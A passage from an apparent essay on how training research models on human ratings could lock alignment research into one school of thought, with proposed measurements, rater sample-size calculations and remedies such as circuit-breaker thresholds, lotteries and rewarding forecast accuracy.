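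The developer should also keep the early version running to score new papers. If the newest version rates this year's papers well above last year's and the early version doesn't, the judge has probably changed more than the research has. However, the early version was trained before newer methods existed, so it may underrate good work that uses them.

The gap can also widen for good reasons. If an experiment refutes an idea behind 40 of the theoretical proposals, a better judge should rate them lower. The group can exclude proposals whose claims have since been tested and calculate the gap for the rest.

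*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) scored successive language models on how often they picked the proposal that experienced researchers preferred, using a fixed set of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the set is too small to reveal a slow drift. All the proposals also came from empirical research areas, so the comparison can't show whether models favour a school of thought.

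Another company's current model is a poor substitute for an early version, because the two companies' models may have the same tastes. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) asked eight models to choose between two next steps for a research project. The project's researchers had recommended one, and the other came from a similar paper. In 24 of 80 cases, at least four models chose the step from the similar paper regardless of which option came first.

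### Comparing readers of AI research with other people

If AI-produced research shapes its readers' standards, people who read a lot of it should judge papers differently from people who read little. A developer could test this by recruiting a panel from each group and asking both to score the same papers from different schools of thought, with the authors' names hidden. The less exposed panel would be the baseline.

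Self-selection could cause a false alarm, because people who already like experiments may read more AI-written experimental papers. A fellowship could avoid this problem by assigning reading lists at random.

The developer can also have each year's newcomers rate the same papers. If the 2028 cohort favours empirical work more on its first day than the 2026 cohort did, selection has changed. If the two cohorts start out alike but their ratings diverge during training, the training or the reading is responsible. Either change would strengthen the loop, but the remedies differ.

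Reviewers may be able to tell that a paper came from an AI system even when names are hidden. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, reviewers who didn't know the sources labelled 86% of the AI proposals and 39% of the human papers as AI-generated. To prevent reviewers' like or dislike of AI prose from affecting the comparison, the papers should all be human-written, or one model should reword them all.

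Alignment researchers who have read less AI-produced work may also become hard to find. A developer could collect their scores now. Later it might have to recruit from neighbouring fields, whose members would differ from the more exposed alignment researchers in more than what they have read.

### Agreement without accuracy

To test for the whole loop, the developer checks whether raters agree more with one another over time without getting better at predicting experimental results. It collects designs of experiments with unpublished results, asks raters to predict the results, and repeats this every year with new experiments. If a school of thought is gaining support because its ideas are right, agreement and accuracy should rise together, whereas under lock-in only agreement should rise.

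Unpublished results matter because neither people nor models can look them up. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) illustrates the general argument with Mendeleev's periodic table, which predicted the density and atomic weight of gallium years before anyone isolated the metal.

Scoring each rater separately can give the wrong answer, for a reason that follows from a formula in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012). With squared errors,

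error of the group's average = average error of its members − variance of their forecasts

Suppose three raters predict how many of 100 deceptive conversations a probe will catch, and the answer turns out to be 50.

| | Forecasts | Members' average squared error | Variance | Squared error of the group's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40, 60, 80 | 367 | 267 | 100 |
| They copy one another | 60, 60, 60 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
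| They adopt the most optimistic view | 80, 80, 80 | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| They learn how probes work | 50, 52, 54 | 7 | 3 | 4 |

When the raters copy one another, the typical rater's error falls by almost three quarters, although the group has learned nothing. A developer who tracked only individual accuracy would mistake this for progress. The developer can tell copying from learning by measuring the error of the group's average.

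*The Curious Anomaly of Skewed Judgment Distributions and Systematic Error* points out that the formula always holds, and that a more varied group may have members who are more often wrong. The formula therefore doesn't show that variety makes groups more accurate. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* reports that experiments on whether groups do better when members see one another's estimates have had mixed results.

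Forecasting accuracy could also stay flat even while the field is learning, if researchers run the most predictable experiments first. Having the less exposed panel forecast the same experiments would control for this. Each school should supply some of the experiments, since a dominant school might otherwise choose only questions it expects to get right. Some forecasts should concern the next generation of models, because the schools may predict the same results for current models.

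### How well can experts forecast research?

In one study, experts agreed with one another but couldn't predict results. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked 25 language processing researchers which of two ideas had done better on a set of benchmarks. Five people judged each pair within a topic they knew, and alignment was one of the five topics. Their majority vote was right on 48.9% of 45 pairs, which is about chance.

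Individual researchers sided with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, not much more than the roughly 69% expected if five people tossed coins. With three people, the coin-toss figure would be 75%, so a developer who shrank its panel would see agreement rise even if the researchers' judgments were no more alike.

The experts seemed to share at least one bias, since Wen and colleagues report that the experts were often misled when the more mathematically complex idea was the worse one. A school's habits could mislead raters in a similar way. Wen and colleagues also trained a language model on 6,000 earlier pairs. It got 64.4% of the experts' 45 pairs right and scored 63.6% on unpublished ideas. With so few pairs, each figure for the 45 has a margin of error of roughly 15 points.

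Results from other fields are more encouraging. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 projects, 66 of which had results, and found that the average forecast predicted the actual effect quite well. Expertise in the field didn't make forecasters more accurate. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) applied forecasting to repeats of classic psychology experiments.

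Alignment researchers tried a small version of this with emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model on narrowly bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in general. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that they had asked people to predict the result before hearing it, and that people hadn't expected it. This shows that asking for predictions before publication is practical, but one surprise isn't enough to measure a school's accuracy, especially if the researchers ran the survey because the result was surprising.

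A developer should interpret raters' confidence carefully, because DellaVigna and Vivalt found that more confident forecasters were less accurate. In *SciPredict* (2026), by contrast, experts predicted only about 20% of natural-science results correctly, but their accuracy rose from about 5% to about 80% as they judged the outcome more predictable without an experiment. The language models scored 14% to 26%, and their confidence did not indicate which answers were reliable. Judging whether one's own answer is right and judging whether a result is predictable may be different skills, so the developer should record both judgements.

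### Which tests of taste would lock-in inflate?

Researchers have started to measure "research taste", the ability to choose good problems and experiments. Whether such a test can warn of lock-in depends on who decides the right answers.

TastyBench, released in December 2025, ranks 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models by citation velocity, or how quickly a paper gathers citations. Leading models of the time were poor at predicting the ranking. In a locked-in field, the dominant school's papers would presumably gather citations fastest. If so, a model that had absorbed that school's preferences would score better as lock-in worsened.

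Expert preferences have the same weakness. The ten researchers in Baig and colleagues' study at first agreed 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. They then discussed the proposals in pairs and revised their scores. After revising, they agreed with researchers outside their pair 49% of the time overall, but 68% of the time when the rater reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues built their test from confident ratings with a clear gap in scores. This is a sensible way to remove noise, but it could select for shared assumptions if confident experts are no more accurate.

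Their recordings of the discussions help to separate misunderstandings from real disagreement. In 17% of cases, somebody had misread the proposal. In 23%, the researchers expected different things of a technique or of future AI systems, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. A rise in agreement would be harmless if it came from fewer misreadings, but more worrying if researchers' expectations and weightings converged and forecasts didn't improve.

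In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) score models on measured results instead of opinion. The model under test designs experiments on eight AI development problems, and a second model carries them out. Jaffe and Sherburn then compare how much computing time the model and the best human expert need to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Agreement among members of a dominant school couldn't inflate this number. But Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems with quick, checkable feedback, and lock-in is most dangerous where such feedback is missing.

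A forecasting test can also lose its value if developers train on it. Wen and colleagues suggest using their forecaster as a reward model, as does *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026). Rewarding research for its predicted results would probably be better than rewarding it for a school's approval. Developers would still need a set of experiments never used in training to check whether the forecasts were improving.

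### What the measurements would miss

The effective number is calculated from each school's share of the papers, so it leaves out schools that never formed. Two equal schools give exactly 2, whether or not AI-produced research discouraged a third from starting.

AI proposals that match no human paper might hint at such missing schools. Reviewers in Zhong and colleagues' experiment gave these proposals 47 out of 100 for expected success, compared with 54 for AI proposals that matched a human paper. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched ideas are weaker directions, not overlooked opportunities. I think this goes too far, because nobody tested the ideas, and reviewers in a locked-in field would also expect unfamiliar ideas to fail.

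The count of schools also depends on who labels the papers. If 45% of a field's papers are empirical, 45% are interpretability and 10% are theory, the effective number is 2.58. Someone who counts interpretability as empirical work, as Carlsmith does, would get 1.38 from the same papers. A change of labeller could therefore look like a collapse in the number of schools. The opposite error could also occur if a model trained on the dominant school's papers stops recognising a minority school and labels its papers as something else. Relabelling a fixed sample every year, with labellers from each school, would expose both errors.

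Coarse labels miss changes within a category. Trehan and Chopra sorted research directions into five types, such as scaling up a method or explaining its mechanism. In 24% of the cases where a model consistently rejected the authors' direction, it chose another direction of the same type.

### How many raters would it take?

Suppose that less exposed raters choose the empirical paper over the theoretical one 60% of the time, and exposed raters 70%. A developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. If each rater makes one choice, each panel needs

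n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353

people. The two panels together would need about 706, more than the estimated 620 people who worked full-time at technical AI safety organisations in 2025. For comparison, a 2024 survey, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, reached about 125 alignment researchers.

Asking each rater for more choices helps only partly, because one person's choices resemble each other. If each rater makes 20 choices and the correlation between them is 0.2, each choice gives about a fifth as much information as an independent one. Each panel then needs about 85 people. In a panel of ten, a change from 60% to 70% is a difference of only one person. Panels of 85 might be feasible for the field as a whole, but not for one research group.

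The sample sizes this arithmetic requires are much easier to reach when measuring models. A research model can write 353 proposals before training and another 353 afterwards whenever the developer asks, although people still have to label them. Measuring forecasting is harder, because detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70% would take about 353 unpublished results at each of two dates, roughly eight times as many as Wen and colleagues gave their experts.

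### Which signs would come first?

| Sign | When it could first appear | Related tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| A new reward model favours one school more than the early version did | Before the new version trains anything | Baig and colleagues scored successive models on fixed pairs, but not by school |
| The research model's open proposals shift towards one school | Within days of training | Zhong and colleagues compared the variety of AI proposals and human papers |
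| Exposed raters or newer cohorts favour one school more | After a year or more of reading | Gusev compared reviewers' criticisms in successive years, but not their taste or reading |
| Agreement rises without better forecasts | After several years of results | Wen and colleagues measured agreement and accuracy together, but only once |

The earliest signs are the easiest to explain away. A shift in a reward model might be a correction, and only the forecasts can show whether it was. If each round lasts a year, a takeover that needs only three rounds could be nearly complete before they do.

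## What could interrupt the loop?

A developer can act against the loop all the time or only when something seems to be going wrong. A standing safeguard, such as a rule that half of every rating panel must come from outside the group, works in every round but also adds a burden each time. A circuit breaker stops or changes the process when a measurement crosses a threshold. The group writes down the threshold and the action in advance, ideally before anyone knows which school of thought the rule will restrain. A circuit breaker adds little burden until it trips, but it only helps if somebody measures the right thing in time.

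### A trading halt for research

US stock exchanges stop trading across the whole market when the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls a preset percentage below the previous day's close, so nobody has to decide during a crash whether it is serious enough. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, an official guide for investors, gives the thresholds as 7%, 13% and 20%. According to the SEC, the US securities regulator, a 7% or 13% fall before 3:25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes, and each of these halts can happen only once a day. A 20% fall ends trading for the day.

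Thresholds can also be too tight. Until 1998, the New York Stock Exchange stopped trading for 30 minutes when the Dow Jones average fell 350 points, and for an hour when it fell 550. The Los Angeles Times reported in *SEC Approves New 'Circuit Breakers' for Stock Trading* that the SEC had raised the first trigger to about 900 points because of concern that early halts might spark panic selling.

A research group could adopt a rule like this:

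1. Every new reward model first scores the group's archive of 200 old proposals. If the gap between schools, divided by the spread of the scores, is more than 1.5 times what it was for the first version, the new model trains nothing until people from each school have examined the proposals behind the change.
2. After each training run, the research model writes 400 proposals on topics of its own choosing, and labellers from each school sort them. If the larger school's odds are more than double the baseline, the group goes back to the previous research model and fills half of the next panel with outside raters.
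3. If raters have agreed more and more for two years while the error of their average forecast hasn't fallen, the group stops training on ratings. It trains only on measured results until the forecasts improve.

If the larger school wrote 60% of the proposals at baseline, the second threshold is 75%. A sample of 400 would almost never reach this threshold by chance, but a sample of 50 would give a false alarm once or twice in a hundred tests. In the two-school model with γ = 2, the research model crosses this threshold in the second round, when the larger school has 69% of the raters. With γ = 10, it crosses in the first round.

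The numbers are a starting point, and a group would want to adjust them after a year of baseline measurements. The comparison with markets also has limits, because a count of schools depends on who does the labelling, whereas everyone accepts the value of a stock index. A pause in trading may also help by giving traders time to find out what is going on, but a pause in training produces no evidence about which school is right. The second and third steps therefore change what the group trains on as well as pausing training.

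### Training that copies the raters' split

Developers can lower γ by stopping training early or by using a larger penalty for moving away from the starting model. Xiao and colleagues propose a more exact method, preference matching. It replaces the penalty with a bonus for variety, so that training maximises the average of

reward − ln(probability of the output)

At the optimum, each output's probability is proportional to exp(reward), so a panel split 60/40 gets research split 60/40, whatever the starting model preferred.

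To make this work for text, Xiao and colleagues had to restrict it to responses that resemble natural language. Compared with standard training, the restricted version reduced the distance between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's by 29% for Llama-2-7B (from 2.23 to 1.57) and by 41% for OPT-1.3B, so more than half of the mismatch remained. Both models were small, and the study compared their preferences with a reward model's, not with people's.

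The main objection to matching is that it preserves careless ratings just as it preserves differences between schools of thought, so the research model would skip a proper control condition as often as its raters overlook one. A group could instead train a separate reward model for each school and give each a fixed share of the research. Strong training would then still enforce the standards within each school.

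Matching can't restore a school either. A panel that is already 96% empirical would get 96% empirical research.

### Penalising repeated ideas

A developer can also leave the training alone and change how it selects from the research model's ideas. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, tested this on profiles of 95 AI researchers in five subfields. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote five research directions for each person and scored how well each one fitted that person's skills, knowledge of the literature and room to grow. The selection procedure then picked one direction per person, maximising

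fit − 0.2 × similarity to the closest direction already picked

Suppose an experimental idea has a fit of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.7 to something already on the list, while a theoretical idea has a fit of 0.75 and a similarity of 0.4. After the similarity penalty, they score 0.66 and 0.67, so the theoretical idea ranks higher. If its fit were 0.70, it would rank lower. A penalty of this size can reverse a small difference in fit but not a large one.

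The penalty lowered the average similarity between each direction and its nearest neighbour from 0.663 to 0.608, while the average fit barely changed, from 0.774 to 0.773. Without the penalty, directions written by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, were more alike (0.689) than Haiku's. Similarity also grew with the number of researchers the system served.

Sixteen AI researchers compared small sets of these directions with sets from a simpler system that was given only each person's biography and paper titles. They preferred the new sets more often for both variety and quality. But the same language model wrote the ideas and judged their fit, and nobody carried out the research, so the true loss in quality is unknown.

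The method compares texts rather than schools of thought, so the penalty could remove a critique as a duplicate of the paper it attacks. Xu and colleagues also pick only from ideas that suit each researcher, so a group that employs no theorists will get a more varied set of experiments rather than theoretical work.

### Keeping the old ratings

A developer training a new reward model can use only the newest ratings or combine them with all the earlier ones. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared these options over four rounds of training. A large reward model stood in for human raters and judged pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions in each round. Smaller reward models learned from those judgements and trained a 410-million-parameter language model.

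Keeping the ratings from every round worked better than using only the newest ratings or sampling from all rounds to hold the total constant. However, the compute needed to train the reward model grew in proportion to the number of rounds. When each round continued from the last model, and that model had learned to exploit its reward model, later rounds failed to repair it. Restarting from the original model each round was the most reliable choice, which is a reason for a research group to keep a copy of its research model from before any training on ratings.

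The simulated raters in this experiment never changed their minds, so old ratings were as good as new ones. In the lock-in loop the raters change, and old ratings would matter because they preserve an earlier balance of opinion. In the two-school model with γ = 2, if each reward model learns equally from every panel so far, a school that starts at 60% of the panel needs nine rounds instead of three to reach 96%.

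So old ratings delay the loop, but new ones gradually outnumber them, just as new training data outnumbers old. Researchers disagree about how much original data it takes to prevent model collapse, the decline in quality when models train on the output of earlier models. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable? (2024)* reports that errors level off if developers keep the real data, while *Strong Model Collapse (2024)* finds that the decline generally persists unless the synthetic share shrinks to zero. *Position (2025)* argues that keeping a fixed share of real data is enough to prevent collapse in one well-known result, but that nobody has shown it to be necessary.

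A developer could give the original ratings a fixed weight so that their influence never fades. But those ratings reflect the original panel's majority view. If the first panel was 60% empirical and its ratings always count for half, the empirical school still settles at 90% of the raters. Old ratings also go out of date when an experiment refutes something the first raters believed, and a developer who removes the outdated ones has to decide which beliefs have been refuted.

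### Raters from outside the loop

Reserving places for people who learned the field without AI-produced research changes the panel directly. In the two-school model, an even split is stable only if these raters make up more than 1 − 1/γ of each panel. A group that trains as hard as developers usually do would need them in nearly every seat. It therefore makes sense to weaken the training first, since just over 9% would be enough at γ = 1.1.

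Choosing outsiders at random wouldn't help the smallest schools of thought much, because a random panel of 100 would include about one person from an agent foundations organisation.

Wei and colleagues encountered the same problem with images and calculated the cost of protecting the rare classes. Their simulated users initially wanted only aeroplanes. The goal was to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks at 8% of the output each, when a new photograph of any of these cost 25 to 30 times as much as one of an aeroplane.

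| Fresh photographs added each round | Share of training data | Cost per round | All four classes at 8% after 20 rounds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of every class | 50% | 41,000 | No |
| Equal numbers of every class | 80% | 65,600 | Yes |
| Mix chosen to protect the four classes | 33% | 44,043 | Yes |

The targeted mix met the goal for a third less than the even mix. This result comes from a single run with simulated users, but reserving places for named schools of thought would probably also require fewer outsiders than reserving them for outsiders in general.

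It also creates a new difficulty, because somebody has to decide what counts as a school. Any small group with an unusual opinion would have a reason to claim a seat. Raters who have avoided AI-produced research may also be poor judges of methods that appeared in it, so the group would give up some competence for independence.

### Research chosen by lot

A group can keep the same raters but reserve some of its research effort for work they didn't choose. Science funders have tried this with lotteries. From 2017, the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany had a jury pick the best 15 to 20 proposals in each round of a programme for risky ideas. The foundation then drew the same number by lottery from all the eligible proposals, including the jury's picks. In *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*, Knoke reports that 60% of the projects in each group led to publications.

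DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025), a summary of a talk by the foundation's programme director, adds that the lottery funded more projects from minority subject areas. Large fields had already won grants roughly in proportion to their applications under the jury, and small fields came closer to doing so with the lottery. This is the closest evidence on how a lottery might affect schools of thought, but it concerns subject areas, and both accounts come from the foundation or its staff.

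The equal publication rates are only weak evidence that the jury couldn't tell which proposals would succeed among those that had already passed a first check. Some of the jury's favourites were probably also drawn by lot, which would make the groups look alike, and a count of publications wouldn't show the importance of a single discovery.

Results in Britain are less encouraging. The Natural Environment Research Council (NERC) funds its top-rated proposals and draws lots among the next tier. NERC (2025) found slightly smaller gaps between demographic groups than under its earlier schemes, but the differences were often not statistically significant and were partly due to luck in the draw. Drawing lots among all the fundable proposals would have had little more effect, because a lottery can't correct bias in the ratings that decide who enters it.

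The same limit would apply to schools of thought. Suppose that 20 of 100 proposals come from theorists, and a panel of mostly empirical researchers admits 60 of the 100 to a lottery for 20 places. About four theoretical proposals will win if the panel admits 12 of them, but only about one will if it considers theory unsound and admits three. The entry check should therefore cover only faults that every school recognises, or each school should check its own proposals.

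Lotteries may change who applies. The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, reported in *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) that applications had risen from about 600 to over 1,100 a round. About 60% passed the quality check. If theorists have stopped proposing work because they expect to lose, a lottery might bring some of them back. But the academy measured diversity in people's backgrounds and universities, not in their ideas. It extended the trial to 2028 partly because it didn't yet know how the research had turned out.

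Critics at a conference held by the Volkswagen Foundation objected that quality must decide who gets funding and that anything else is arbitrary. The objection is strong where reviewers can recognise quality. It is weaker near the funding cut-off, where they mostly can't, and weaker still where their idea of quality is itself in doubt.

### Rewarding results

The remedies so far preserve a minority school whether or not it is right. A developer could also reward the research model for being right. The model might have to attach a forecast to every experiment it proposes and be rewarded for accuracy when the results come in. To stop it from choosing experiments with obvious outcomes, the developer could score each forecast against the raters' own, so that a forecast matching theirs earns nothing. If the raters give a method a 30% chance of working and the research model gives it 70%, success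 adds ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, to the model's reward, and failure subtracts the same amount.

Another option is an audit. One team secretly trains a model to have a fault, such as a hidden goal, and the research model earns a reward if the method it proposes finds the fault. Rival schools could also run adversarial collaborations, in which they design an experiment together and agree in advance what each result would mean.

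How much weight would results need? Let x be the dominant school's share of the raters. Its lead in the ratings is L = ln(x/(1 − x)). Suppose that judged by results it is worse by d, on the same scale. If results have weight w and ratings have weight 1 − w, the dominant school's total lead is

(1 − w)L − wd

This is negative, so that training favours the other school, only if

w > L / (L + d)

Take d = 1, which means that a judge who looked only at results would prefer the smaller school's work in 73% of comparisons.

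| Dominant school's share of raters | Lead in the ratings, L | Weight that results need |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 58% |
| 96% | 3.18 | 76% |

With γ = 2 and no outside raters, a developer who waits three rounds has to give results 76% of the weight instead of 29%, even though the evidence against the dominant school is just as strong. With weaker evidence (d = 0.2), results need 67% of the weight at the start and 94% three rounds later.

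A developer that doesn't need to reverse the majority at once can make the dominant school's share start falling with only 1 − 1/γ times these weights. That is half as much for γ = 2, but 90% as much for γ = 10.

Anthropic's automated researchers offer some indirect support, since they abandoned a popular method when another scored better on benchmarks. But those agents got scores within half an hour, and many alignment questions have no measurable result this year or next. If a theory concerns systems nobody has built, its supporters may have nothing to forecast. Their school would then look worse when judged by results, even if it was right, and a large w would make it disappear faster. Planted faults have a similar problem, because a research model learns to find the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.

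### The remedies in the two-school model

The table shows the larger school's share of raters after four rounds, starting from 60%. The last row assumes that the smaller school's work is better by d = 1.

| Remedy | γ = 2 | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | over 99.99% |
| Preference matching (lowers γ to 1) | 60% | 60% |
| Keeping all old ratings | 87% | over 99.99% |
| 30% outside raters, evenly split | 76% | 85% |
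| 30% of research reserved, evenly split | 76% | 85% |
| Both of the last two | 58% | 74% |
| Results count for 30% of the reward | 6% | under 0.01% |

Rewarding results is the only remedy here that can turn a mistaken majority into a minority. With γ = 10, however, the outcome is very sensitive to the weight on results. If that weight were 25% instead of 30%, the larger school would pass 99.99%. When the smaller school wins, it also takes over completely, so the group would need other safeguards against that school's mistakes.

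Outside raters and reserved research work better together than alone. If ρ is the reserved share of research, an even split is stable when

(1 − ε)(1 − ρ)γ < 1

For γ = 2, either measure alone must exceed 50%, but 30% of each is enough. If the developer also weakens training until γ is 1.2, 10% of each is enough. Several mild measures may therefore be easier to tolerate than one drastic one. A bonus for research that raters from rival schools both endorse might add to the effect, though it could favour bland, inoffensive work.

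### Is this a subsidy for bad research?

Reserving research time for rival schools would sometimes be wasteful. If the empirical school is right, every hour reserved for its rivals produces less than it could have, and the people who defend the reservation will have no results to support their case.

Whether supporting a rival school is worthwhile depends on how likely the dominant school is to be wrong and how valuable an active alternative would then be. Suppose a group reserves 10% of its effort for a rival school for a year, and that effort is wasted if the rival is wrong. If the rival has a 10% chance of being right, supporting it is worthwhile when the benefit if it is right would exceed 0.9 years of the group's total output. At a 1% chance, the benefit would have to exceed about ten years of output.

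Either could be true in alignment, where the mistake might be deploying a dangerous system. But with high enough stakes, this argument would justify funding any idea that somebody can connect to a catastrophe, so a group needs limits that don't depend on the stakes. It can require work to meet the standards that all the schools share, such as honest reporting and valid proofs. It can also grant the reserved effort for a few years at a time and ask each school to say at the start what it expects to show by the end. This fits the finding from simulations of scientists that diversity should last long enough for a fair test and then end.

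Agent foundations is the hard case, since its supporters might honestly answer that three years won't settle anything. But theory is cheap, so a handful of salaries would keep the research going, and the group could put off larger spending until there was something to test.

### Who sets the thresholds?

A circuit breaker works badly if the people it restrains can switch it off. Once a group is 90% empirical, empiricists will probably also manage it, hire the labellers and decide whether an alarm was false. They could weaken the rule in good faith, because they would see a rising share of empirical work as progress and assume that a threshold that keeps setting off the alarm is badly calibrated.

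Stock exchanges have the same conflict of interest, since they lose business during a halt. They propose the thresholds for halts, but the SEC has to approve them, so an exchange can't change them while the market is falling. Approval doesn't guarantee strict rules, as the looser thresholds of 1998 show.

Alignment research has no regulator of this kind. The best substitute may be to set rules while the schools are still fairly balanced, when each has reason to accept a rule that might one day protect it. They could agree that any school may demand a measurement and that loosening a threshold requires every school's consent. An outside body, such as a university or government institute, could hold the archive of old proposals and the early reward model so that nobody inside the group could quietly replace the baseline.

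If every school had a veto, a tiny faction could block a sensible change or hold up training to win concessions. It would be safer to let small schools trigger a short pause and a public measurement, and to leave longer halts to the outside body. That body's members would need enough expertise to judge the dispute, but in a small field most people with that expertise belong to one of the schools.
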